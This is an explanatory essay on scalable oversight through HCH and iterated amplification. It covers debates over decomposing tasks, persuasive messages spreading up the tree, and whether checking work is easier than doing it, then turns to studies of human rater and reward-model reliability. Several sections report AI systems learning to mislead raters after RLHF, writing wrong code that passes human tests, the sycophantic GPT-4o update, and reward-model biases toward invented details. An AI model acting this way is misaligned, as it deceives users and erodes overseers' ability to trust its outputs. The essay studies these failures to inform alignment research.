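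This argument is about what "better raters" means. More careful readers at the bottom of the tree would not address Wentworth's objection. Recruiting people who are unusually good at dividing work and noticing gaps would, if such people exist and can do this for every problem that comes up. Saunders's manual for splitting questions is an attempt to write down in advance how to divide the work.

### Messages that win because they persuade

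Wentworth sees a danger in how answers travel up the tree, even if every problem splits perfectly. A copy of H far down the tree could ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with an argument attached. If the person one level up finds the argument alarming, they include it in their own answer, and the next person does the same. How far the message gets depends on how convincing it is, whether or not it is true.

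A tree that grows exponentially will produce many of these messages even if each copy seldom writes one. As the messages move up the tree, people have to choose which to pass on. The person at the top may therefore receive the most persuasive of a huge number of messages, even though nobody set out to select for persuasiveness and everyone was trying their best. Wentworth calls this memetic selection. Hubinger hoped that control over the humans and their policy would prevent it.

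Some arithmetic shows how sensitive the outcome is. Give each person $k$ helpers, and suppose that a person passes on any stray message they receive with probability $q$. If each helper sends up such a message with probability $p$, the person above does so with probability

$$p' = 1-(1-qp)^k \approx kqp \quad\text{when } p \text{ is small.}$$

Suppose HCH has ten levels, each person has ten helpers, and one in a thousand answers at the bottom contains a stray message. If people pass on 5% of the stray messages they see, the rate halves at every level, and the top person gets one about once in a million questions. If they pass on 20%, the rate roughly doubles at every level, and the top person gets one about half the time.

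Now suppose that people pass on 5% of ordinary stray messages, but 20% of the one in a thousand that are exceptionally persuasive. At the bottom, ordinary messages outnumber exceptional ones by about a thousand to one. Each level favours the exceptional ones by a factor of four, which compounds to about a million over ten levels ($4^{10}$), so at the top they outnumber the ordinary ones by about a thousand to one. A developer who tested H on typical stray messages would see 95% of them rejected and would not foresee this reversal.

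Better people can therefore defeat the selection, but the ability they need is narrow. With ten helpers each, H has to reject more than 90% of even the most persuasive messages, and with a hundred helpers, more than 99%. The model is crude, since a suspicious H could ask another copy to check the argument instead of deciding alone. It also omits Wentworth's observation that people reflexively leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes the problem worse because an answer without its counterevidence is more convincing and so spreads further. The same problem arises when someone picks the top-rated of many candidates, but here the selection happens within the tree, before anyone trains an AI to produce answers that people in the tree would approve.

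### Copies of one person, with unlimited help

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who was himself sceptical of HCH, thought that Wentworth's argument relied too heavily on human institutions. The people in institutions have different interests, even if most are consciously trying to help. People are also expensive, so institutions have to economise on them. Coordination might stop being scarce if adding another coordinator cost nothing.

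Dai's stronger argument came from economic theory. Economists try to explain why large hierarchical firms exist, when everyone could instead be an independent contractor, and why monopolies do damage. According to Dai, all these explanations depend on people having different values, and most of the inefficiencies disappear from the models if everyone has the same values. Copies of one person would have nearly the same values, so the failures of real organisations may be weak evidence about how those copies would work together.

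Wentworth had read some of the same economics and drawn the opposite lesson. He thought the main obstacle was credit assignment, which means finding out whose contribution made a result good or bad. This is partly an information problem, though economists usually treat it as one of incentives, so even a group with a single goal has to solve it. People can learn from prices, for example, what a resource is worth elsewhere, which is useful whether or not anyone is selfish.

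Another commenter supported him with a story about a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating over takeaways and walks with friends. Then they agreed that each person could do as they liked and pay the house a dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid, and the negotiations mostly stopped. The price saved everyone from having to work out how bad each outing was for the others. It wasn't there to prevent cheating, because the housemates already trusted each other to report honestly.

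Dai accepted this but wasn't much persuaded, because a tree with endless free labour can work out other people's costs even if doing so is slow and laborious. He asked why shared aims and unlimited free labour together still wouldn't be enough. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who got along and weren't trying to take credit from one another, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He also argued that if extra coordinators helped much, companies would already spend more on them than on anything else, though he allowed that managers might avoid hiring people who would compete with them for influence.

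The start-ups are decent evidence that shared aims aren't enough. But they had twenty people and a payroll, so they can't show what happens when help is unlimited, and no human institution could. Someone else suggested devoting 90% or even 99% of the tree to designing incentives, monitoring and training in good reasoning. Wentworth pointed out that the tree would have to do that work too, and thought it would be about as hard as the alignment problem.

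### Shah's disanalogies

Shah agreed with Dai that the comparison with bureaucracies fails in places, and listed where. He had predicted the disappointing result of Ought's relay experiment before anyone ran it, so the disagreement can't be explained by his not knowing how people perform in such tests.

Shah began by saying that people in typical bureaucracies don't seem at all aligned with the bureaucracy's goals. Wentworth asked why simulated humans, or an AI that imitates them, would be any different. Shah was picturing an AI trained to do a task at roughly human level, without the other things that humans want. He conceded that getting such an AI might be the hard part, but regarded that as a separate problem from bureaucracy. He also argued that even if the copies did have human desires, there should be less politics among them because they are identical. This doesn't answer Wentworth's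 point about persuasion, because that point doesn't depend on politics.

Shah also argued that developers can prepare an elaborate protocol for working together once and give it to every copy of the model, whereas a human organisation has to teach it to each employee. With the same budget, the copies could therefore use a far more sophisticated protocol. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if HCH depends on such protocols, they should be central to the proposals, and testing them on people should be a high priority. He didn't know of anyone apart from Ought who was running such tests.

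Wentworth found the argument from size the least convincing. Shah argued that if each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of $2^{100}$ agents, which could use strategies unavailable to any human organisation. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He accepted that something might change at astronomical sizes, but said that this is true of anything and that he saw no particular reason to expect an improvement. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a larger group of copies at least slightly outperforms a smaller one. He thought it would, partly because small teams of real people outperform individuals.

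Shah later added that powerful bureaucracies have to follow rules imposed by the outside world, while small teams can ignore them. Someone suggested to him that safety measures, such as requiring an AI to keep its reasoning transparent, might burden a tree in the same way. Shah was unsure, but expected developers to pay more attention to the effects of their rules than the public does. He conceded that selection among messages could turn out to be a major problem for methods that split up work, but he knew of no good evidence that it was enough by itself to make teams useless.

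### What a tree of Wentworths would do

Shah and Wentworth compared how they pictured HCH. Shah imagined a group of copies of himself doing far better than he could alone, as long as they had time to learn a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth said he had never before pictured HCH as a tree of copies of himself. When he tried, he thought their output would probably be something like "lol nope", since the copies mostly refused to take part and might politely mutiny.

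Left to organise themselves, his copies would do fine. They would form small teams that worked in person, write to each other on forums, offer bounties for solving problems and trade with independent contractors. He said they would manage mainly because they wouldn't end up using very many Wentworths, though he did expect a small team of them to do much better than he could alone. A commenter replied that strong HCH could support something like this society, provided that every copy of H reliably passed along the necessary pointers. (He added that, to be fair, nobody can rely on that.)

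The same commenter asked whether regular experiments would help. To him, much of the danger of persuasive messages seemed to come from the tree's lack of contact with reality, so he imagined a version in which H works in a science lab and can test a good share of the subquestions. Wentworth said experiments would make him a lot more optimistic. Without them, he said, his copies would spend a huge part of their work staying grounded, using what people already know about the world. The commenter also proposed making H a team, perhaps of Wentworth, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Dai. Wentworth replied that at some point you are simply simulating the community of alignment researchers.

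Wentworth didn't think that persuasive messages would cripple a society of his own copies, because the copies would be watching for such messages. But he wasn't confident, and he was much more pessimistic about societies made of copies of the vast majority of other people. He also distrusted his own optimism, because he thought most people probably believe that an organisation of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are probably wrong.

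This concedes more to HCH's defenders than it may seem to, since it makes the danger of persuasion depend on who H is. It concedes much less about splitting up work, because the Wentworths succeed by not dividing theirs into tiny pieces.

### Whether checking work is easier than doing it

Every person in the tree has to recognise a good answer when one comes back. Wentworth eventually concluded that this was the root of his disagreement with Christiano. The two had already argued about it in spring 2022, in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, where Leike proposed building an AI just capable enough to help find better alignment methods, instead of solving the whole problem first. Wentworth objected that an AI rewarded for promising-looking research also has an incentive to fool the reviewer, and that when such deception is the main worry, evaluating research isn't easier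 than producing it.

Christiano thought the gap between recognising good work and producing it depended on the subject. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people can recognise good work that they could never have produced. The gap is small in fields where everything rests on complicated judgements. He put alignment "somewhere in the middle". Wentworth replied that checking is easy only where somebody has already found a precise formulation of the ideas, which alignment lacks. Christiano answered that a good formulation is also easier to recognise than to invent.

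Wentworth also offered a counting argument, which another commenter illustrated with numbers. Of all the texts that are 10,000 bits long, perhaps $2^{200}$ would strike a reviewer as promising alignment proposals, and only $2^{100}$ of those would work. A proposal picked at random from the promising ones would then work with probability $2^{-100}$. Christiano pointed out that the same count applies to proposals by human authors. He also objected that the conclusion barely depends on how good the reviewer is, unless the reviewer is nearly perfect, which he called obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that they had found a crux. He thought a human author was different because the author can examine the reasoning behind a proposal as well as the finished text.

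The count assumes that the search favours good proposals only because they look good. That assumption is reasonable for an AI that only maximises ratings, but not for a colleague who wants to solve the problem. The argument therefore depends heavily on what training produces, which Tyre and Wentworth also couldn't settle when discussing the garbage-in argument.

Dai cited the history of AES, a widely used encryption standard. He said that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, by discovering the kinds of attack it must withstand. Even so, nobody has proved AES secure. Christiano saw no conflict, since he thought good ciphers, good attacks and good criticisms are all easier to recognise than to devise. Leike, taking a middle position, doubted that unaided people could reject every bad proposal, but was fairly optimistic that people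 with AI assistants could. Such reviewers could safely reject many good proposals too, because the AI can always write more.

In June 2022, Christiano put his view more strongly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky. He wrote that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development, but added that his main hopes for alignment didn't depend on this.

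Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) traces most of their differences to whether checking is generally easy. His best guess was that Christiano thinks it is, which would make delegation workable, and that HCH is the result of repeated delegation. Wentworth thought this belief about checking was almost certainly wrong. He claimed that if he researched any object in his house, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He hadn't noticed them when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. For instance, he had often sat at a desk that forced his neck into a bad angle, and noticed only when his neck began to hurt.

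Several readers replied that the position he described wasn't Christiano's. Mark Xu, who had worked with Christiano, said Christiano didn't think checking was generally easy, and gave hiring as an example of something he considered hard to judge. Shah said he and Christiano claimed only that checking is easier than doing, so a refrigerator with hidden flaws is a counterexample only if the buyer would have found it easier to build a better one. Shah also doubted that the point mattered much for bureaucracies, since in practice large ones often outperform small organisations. Christiano didn't reply. Another critic complained of finding no explanation in the post of why delegation should fail when checking is hard.

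Shah seems right about what he and Christiano had claimed, but the weaker claim doesn't show that the tree's output is safe. If checking is easier than doing, H can get more from the copies than H could produce alone, but the result may still contain a disastrous flaw that no one in the tree can see. Wentworth made this argument in reply to Xu, saying that one property is enough to block delegation if people need it to survive and can't check for it. He suggested strategic deception by an AI as a possible example. Xu answered that deception takes many forms, some of which people can detect, and that developers could learn from those or stop training such systems until they understood them better.

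Some parts of alignment research are probably easier to check than others, too. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith expects people to judge its experimental side fairly well, because they have a good record of judging ordinary science. He is less hopeful about work that people can't test and can only think about, as in philosophy and futurism, where they have reached much less agreement. HCH would face both kinds of question even when helping someone choose between glasses and eye surgery. A rater can check the surgery's complication rate against the trial report, but can't look up how much a small chance of damaged sight should count.

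## How reliable raters have proved to be, and what training does with their errors

Measuring how often raters are wrong requires something to compare them with. A complication rate is easy to look up, but most of what RLHF raters judge has no such answer, so researchers have compared raters with each other, with their own earlier ratings, with experts and with reward models.

Comparing raters with each other is the cheapest option, and it mostly detects random error. Suppose two people choose between the same two answers, and each picks the better one with probability $p$. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

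$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who rated its helpful and harmless assistant only about 63% of the time. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. By the formula, these rates imply that raters are right about 75% and 84% of the time, respectively. But shared mistakes raise the agreement rate while making the ratings worse, so the real accuracy could be a good deal lower.

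### Ratings that reward models reject

Anthropic published its workers' comparisons, and many researchers have since used them to train and test models. Each entry contains a prompt, the answer the worker chose and the one the worker rejected. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) scored both answers with eight highly ranked reward models and counted how many agreed with the worker.

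| Reward models that agreed with the worker | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| One to three | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| Four to seven | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

*How often reward models agreed with the human labels in Anthropic's dataset, from Yeh and colleagues.*

Just over a quarter of the labels had the support of fewer than four of the eight reward models. That isn't an error rate, because reward models make many mistakes too. In tests for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an older reward model matched human judgement on only 69% of the pairs whose labels a cleaning procedure had kept, and on 57% of the pairs whose labels the procedure had reversed. The eight models' judgements also aren't independent if the models learned from similar data.

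To find out what had gone wrong, Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 of the pairs and explain their choices. Some of the original labels were clear mistakes. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the worker preferred an answer that suggested talking with the dog to find out what it needed over one that suggested a dog bed and toys. Mistakes like this accounted for 64% of the cases in which all eight reward models and at least two of the three people disagreed with the original label.

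When the three people disagreed among themselves, it was usually because they had different criteria or different thresholds for an acceptable answer, or because the question was a matter of taste. They could also mark both answers as bad, and often did for the harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic's format hadn't allowed this, so the original worker had to pick the better of two poor answers.

Raters' slips look like random errors, and a second reading should catch most of them. Differences in criteria are harder to average away, because a rater who cares more about warmth than accuracy will judge the next answer the same way. Asking more people then only shows which criterion is more popular.

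An experiment in *RLTHF* (2025) suggests that many of the rejected labels were mistakes. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label that contradicted the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and 20% in a dataset of summary comparisons. On both datasets, a model trained on the altered labels improved more than one trained on the originals.

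However, the method can only correct judgments that depart from the raters' usual pattern, because the reward model learned that pattern from the same raters. If most of them prefer a polished wrong answer, the reward model will probably learn to prefer it too. The method might then wrongly change the judgments of the few raters who noticed the mistake.

### The same rater on another day

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked raters' consistency using PRISM, a dataset in which some people had scored the same exchange more than once. About 20% of 683 repeated or nearly repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. When a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, one person scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

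They then classified 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the exchange was exactly the same both times. In 57% of them, they judged that the rater had no real opinion and gave a number only because the task required one. Political scientists have known about such "non-attitudes" since the 1960s. In another 32%, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, when rating a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one person gave it 87 points the first time and 54 the next. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind.

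Raters' scores also depend on wording. PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful different requests are, includes three pairs of requests that mean the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a rephrased version of it. This is a problem for HCH because H writes the subquestions, and a copy's answer might depend on phrasing that H chose without much thought.

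Inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient. Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Adding more raters in the same mix would average out random error but not this leniency.

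The 18.6% shows how much the result depends on who votes. It doesn't show that the original verdicts were wrong, because the comparison has no correct answers to check them against. A rater who scores every request 100 would also look perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would produce a better reward model.

Better recruitment might not help much either. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, and inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. A developer would have to ask people some questions twice to find out who was consistent.

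### What a single score misses

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what raters notice when they give an answer one overall score. Crowd workers marked 900 pieces of text, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, so a reward model trained on such scores would penalize them only lightly.

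Inattention doesn't explain this, because when the researchers sometimes slipped in an answer to a different question, the workers rated it below the answer beside it more than 97% of the time. However, they also marked these answers as containing more factual errors, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor overall impression of the answers had apparently affected their judgment of the facts.

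This result partly supports splitting up a judgement but also complicates it, because raters asked only about the facts can still be influenced by everything else they see. A bottom-level rater who sees only one claim and its source, not the full answer, might do better.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either assertively or cautiously, without telling the crowd workers who rated the answers. This time they compared the workers' ratings with their own careful labels on 300 examples for each type of error. The workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

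The researchers' labels aren't a perfect standard, since they knew what they were testing. But this is much better evidence of systematic error than a low agreement rate, because the workers' mistakes went in a predictable direction and a model could exploit them just by changing its tone. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 across all the texts, though that alone doesn't show which causes the other. Llama 2, which was trained on a large amount of human feedback, did sound more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores.

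### Crowd workers who use language models

Some ratings attributed to people may come from language models. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise scientific abstracts, then examined their keystrokes and ran the summaries through a program that detects machine-written text. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up about a month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, another platform for online studies, had done so.

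These estimates depend on an imperfect detector, but in a study cited by *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models for open-ended questions. Researchers have tried disabling copy and paste, showing the questions as images, and asking people not to use models. These measures reduce the use of models but don't end it.

Language models are good at summarising, so workers may be more likely to use one for that than for clicking on the better of two answers. A worker who reads ten posts about eye surgery and lists the factors in them is summarising. If five such workers consult the same model, a majority vote among them counts that model's answer five times. Li and Hai's finding that one model's errors are almost perfectly correlated would then apply to a group of apparently independent people. Errors that had looked random between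 workers would become systematic, and a high agreement rate would make the data look better than before.

### Models that learn to convince

As Huang, Zong and colleagues point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, common training methods treat a comparison that split the raters just like one on which everyone agreed. The model then fits the inconsistent labels as closely as the good ones. The damage is greater when the model learns to do something that reliably fools people.

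In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested human raters on tasks with known answers. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct program, and compared the accuracy of these verdicts before and after the model went through RLHF. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs.

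After training, the model wrote partly wrong programs that still passed every test the human evaluators had written. Its code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. The researchers used a standard training process and did not tell the model to deceive anyone, but the outputs that survived training were the ones whose mistakes the usual checks missed.

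The raters had little time and would presumably have caught more with a whole day. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that a developer can measure a rater's error rate once and rely on it afterwards. In the thousand-leaf tree, the rater's error rate stayed at 1% whatever the model did. In the experiment, the model's outputs changed in response to the ratings, and the raters became less accurate although their ability presumably hadn't changed.

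### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In an explanation published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

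This error was almost entirely systematic. So many users gave feedback that their random mistakes would have averaged out almost completely, leaving whatever preferences they shared. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested often had the same preference for agreement.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The testers' impressions turned out to be better evidence than the evaluation and trial results. The trial had much the same weakness as the reward, since both relied on users' approval of what the model told them.

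The episode also partly supports the optimists, because the flattery was obvious enough for the public to notice within days and OpenAI could undo it. But a model that was only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use much longer.

### Biases in the reward model

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that reward models often put more weight on an answer's length, or on whether it agrees with the user, than on whether it is correct, and cites unreliable human feedback as a major reason. That explanation fits what Hosking and colleagues found about factual errors, but it doesn't account for everything reward models get wrong.

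*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes an automatic search for such faults. A language model suggests a feature that might raise an answer's score, and other models rewrite answers to add or remove that feature while changing as little else as possible. The feature counts as a bias if the reward model scores the version with it higher but a separate AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. The search then tries variations on the most promising features.

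They applied this to a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model that ranked first on a leading benchmark at the time. Of the 17 suspected biases they put through a final test on new prompts, 10 held up. When users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with invented details, while the AI judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time. When users asked for opinions on politics, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between the words.

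Some biases appeared only on certain topics. For example, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with lists on how-to questions, but not across a broad mixture of prompts. A developer who checked only the average could easily miss such a bias.

The standard of comparison here was another model, which could in principle have been wrong. But Wang and colleagues also checked by hand that the biases were undesirable, and few people would defend invented facts or triple spacing. The preference for invented details could well come from human raters, who trust assertive text too much. The preference for triple spaces is hard to attribute to raters, and more likely arose while the reward model was learning to generalise from their choices.

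Even perfect ratings might not produce a perfect target, because the reward model can add predictable errors of its own, and training will exploit these as readily as the raters' mistakes. Iterated amplification has the same problem wherever a trained model stands in for H.

### What people still supply when a model does the rating

Developers now use models to do much of the rating. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to decide which of two answers is less harmful. A reward model then learns from these judgements instead of human ones, though in the original version people still rated answers for helpfulness.

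Much still depends on human judgement. Someone has to choose and word the principles. The judging model learned what words like "harmful" mean from human writing, and usually also from earlier human ratings. To check its judgements, developers generally have to compare them with those of people they trust. The arrangement resembles Saunders's third picture, with a model in Bob's place and the principles as the manual. Because the model applies the same principles to every comparison, any mistake by the few people who wrote them is systematic from the start. Ghafouri and colleagues add that their doubts about whether people have stable preferences apply to these principles, and to AI judges, as much as to ordinary ratings.

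The judge's own mistakes add to that. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asks models to tell sound research proposals from unsound ones and compares their verdicts with those of experts who read the same proposals. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3, an open model, erred systematically towards leniency, recognising every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the second figure to 55.6%, but the model then wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals.

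Researchers have also found that AI judges tend to favour their own writing. This is worrying for iterated amplification, because each model helps to judge its successor and may favour answers that resemble its own. Models may also learn to please AI judges, as Wen's learned to please people. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, had the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, though he hadn't measured it.

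### A test of judging safety research

Wentworth and Christiano disagreed about whether people can recognise good alignment research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise what experts consider good, and also measured how much the experts agree with each other.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experiments in AI safety, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, when they discussed their disagreements and could change their scores. They also recorded how confident they were. Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair.

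| | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

*How often other researchers shared a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question, from Baig and colleagues. Chance is 50%.*

Before the discussions, the experts agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance. Discussion didn't increase agreement overall. Agreement rose only for preferences that the experts held with strong confidence afterwards, and there were only 65 such comparisons. Discussion may therefore have helped the experts judge which of their opinions deserved confidence more than it brought their opinions together.

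Baig and colleagues estimated from recordings of the discussions that 17% of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, which is a random error that talking can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. Those differences would remain after a second reading. They resemble the differing criteria that Yeh and colleagues found among people who rated chatbots, although Baig's raters were specialists.

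For the final test, the researchers kept only pairs with strongly held preferences after discussion and scores at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other experts would agree with the chosen label 77% of the time. A more common measure gave 83%, but it covered only 50 of the pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60%, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

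Fable 5 did worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs, which is well below chance and suggests a systematic error. Both the models and the researchers were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

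Changing the order in which a model saw the two proposals could also shift its stated probabilities by up to 25 points. That bias is systematic too, but a developer who knows about it can show each pair in both orders and average the results, as Baig and colleagues did.

General ability doesn't seem to make a model good at this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance here.

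The human standard also has limits. The schedule gave each researcher about six minutes to read and score a proposal, then about four minutes to discuss it. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion, and had a similar complaint about the models' resources. The labels also record one confident researcher's preferences, so a model with better judgement than that researcher would lose marks for it.

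AI has done better when experimental results determine the right answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues report that a system they trained for the task beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would get better results. The proposals in *TASTE* have no results to show which was better, so *TASTE* counts the expert as correct when a model and an expert disagree.

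## Experiments on splitting a judgement into small human steps

Experts who barely agree about a whole research proposal might agree more about its parts, such as whether one cited result supports one claim. Iterated amplification needs something like this to be true of ordinary raters. To test it directly, researchers would split up a task with a known answer, give the pieces to people who make mistakes, and check whether the combined answer is better than one of those people could give alone. Most experiments have tested only part of this.

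### A program in place of the human

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification in 2018 on five computational puzzles. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling the numbers 1 to 64 and had to work out where a given number would end up after as many as 64 shuffles. In another, it had to find the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links. The hand-written program that stood in for H split each question into easier ones. (Sixty-four shuffles, for instance, are 32 shuffles followed by another 32.)

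The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the directly trained model needed tens of millions of correct answers. The smaller number is encouraging because people would have to supply these examples in a real system, although Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more.

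The model began by answering at random, so the experiment shows that training can recover from an unreliable X. It didn't test an unreliable H, because the program standing in for H never made a mistake. If the program had systematically combined answers wrongly, X would have learned the wrong rule, and nothing in the training would have revealed the problem. The paper states that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

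### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ought had people solve programming puzzles in short turns. Each player worked on a puzzle for a few minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who hadn't seen the puzzle before. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

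Accounts of the time limit differ. Wentworth, who heard about the experiment from a participant, thought it was five minutes but wasn't sure. Goldhaber and Evans say it was ten minutes in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ought's own account.

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Even at 90 minutes each, that player could solve 32 puzzles in 48 hours. But many of the puzzles did not get a fair test in the relay, because only 25 of the 40 reached more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. Goldhaber, who led the project, later added that the poor results could have been due to the puzzles, the teams or the software.

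Before anyone played, Shah guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone to solve a hard puzzle about cube numbers, and would probably never finish unless some player could solve the whole thing in ten minutes. He was more hopeful about 45-minute puzzles, where he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore everything the first four had written, work out the answer, and leave instructions for others to turn into code.

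Wentworth relays a similar story from a participant, in which the notes were mostly useless, people kept repeating each other's work, and eventually somebody (usually the same person) ignored the document and solved the puzzle in a single turn. Ought's account is less bleak. Players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer on one puzzle, and on another they came within 0.00000001 of the correct answer.

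Both stories could be true of different puzzles. A player who commented on Ought's account described sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the whole turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. So the relay worked when an earlier player had already split the problem well, which is H's job.

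The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle and failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code. Players could learn from Project Euler that an answer was wrong, but not which line caused the error, and ten minutes each wasn't long enough to find it. The mistake was probably a random slip, which voting should remove if several people write the line separately. In the relay, though, each player inherited the code from the one before.

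### Judging one step of an argument

A relay is a chain of people who can all read everything, whereas each person in HCH sees only one piece. Ought (2020) came closer to HCH in a study of arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews.

An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims, each supported by short quotations, and a second expert picked quotations that undermined each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that claim or subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged every step, and the main claim passed only if every step did.

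| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim split into subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

*How well judges who saw one step at a time sorted true claims from false ones, from Ought. The researchers chose the best scoring rule for each row after seeing the data.*

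Rejecting everything would have scored 51%, so the split arguments carried some information. But the last two rows differ by only about one claim. This comparison matters most for HCH because only the last row involves splitting the argument into subclaims.

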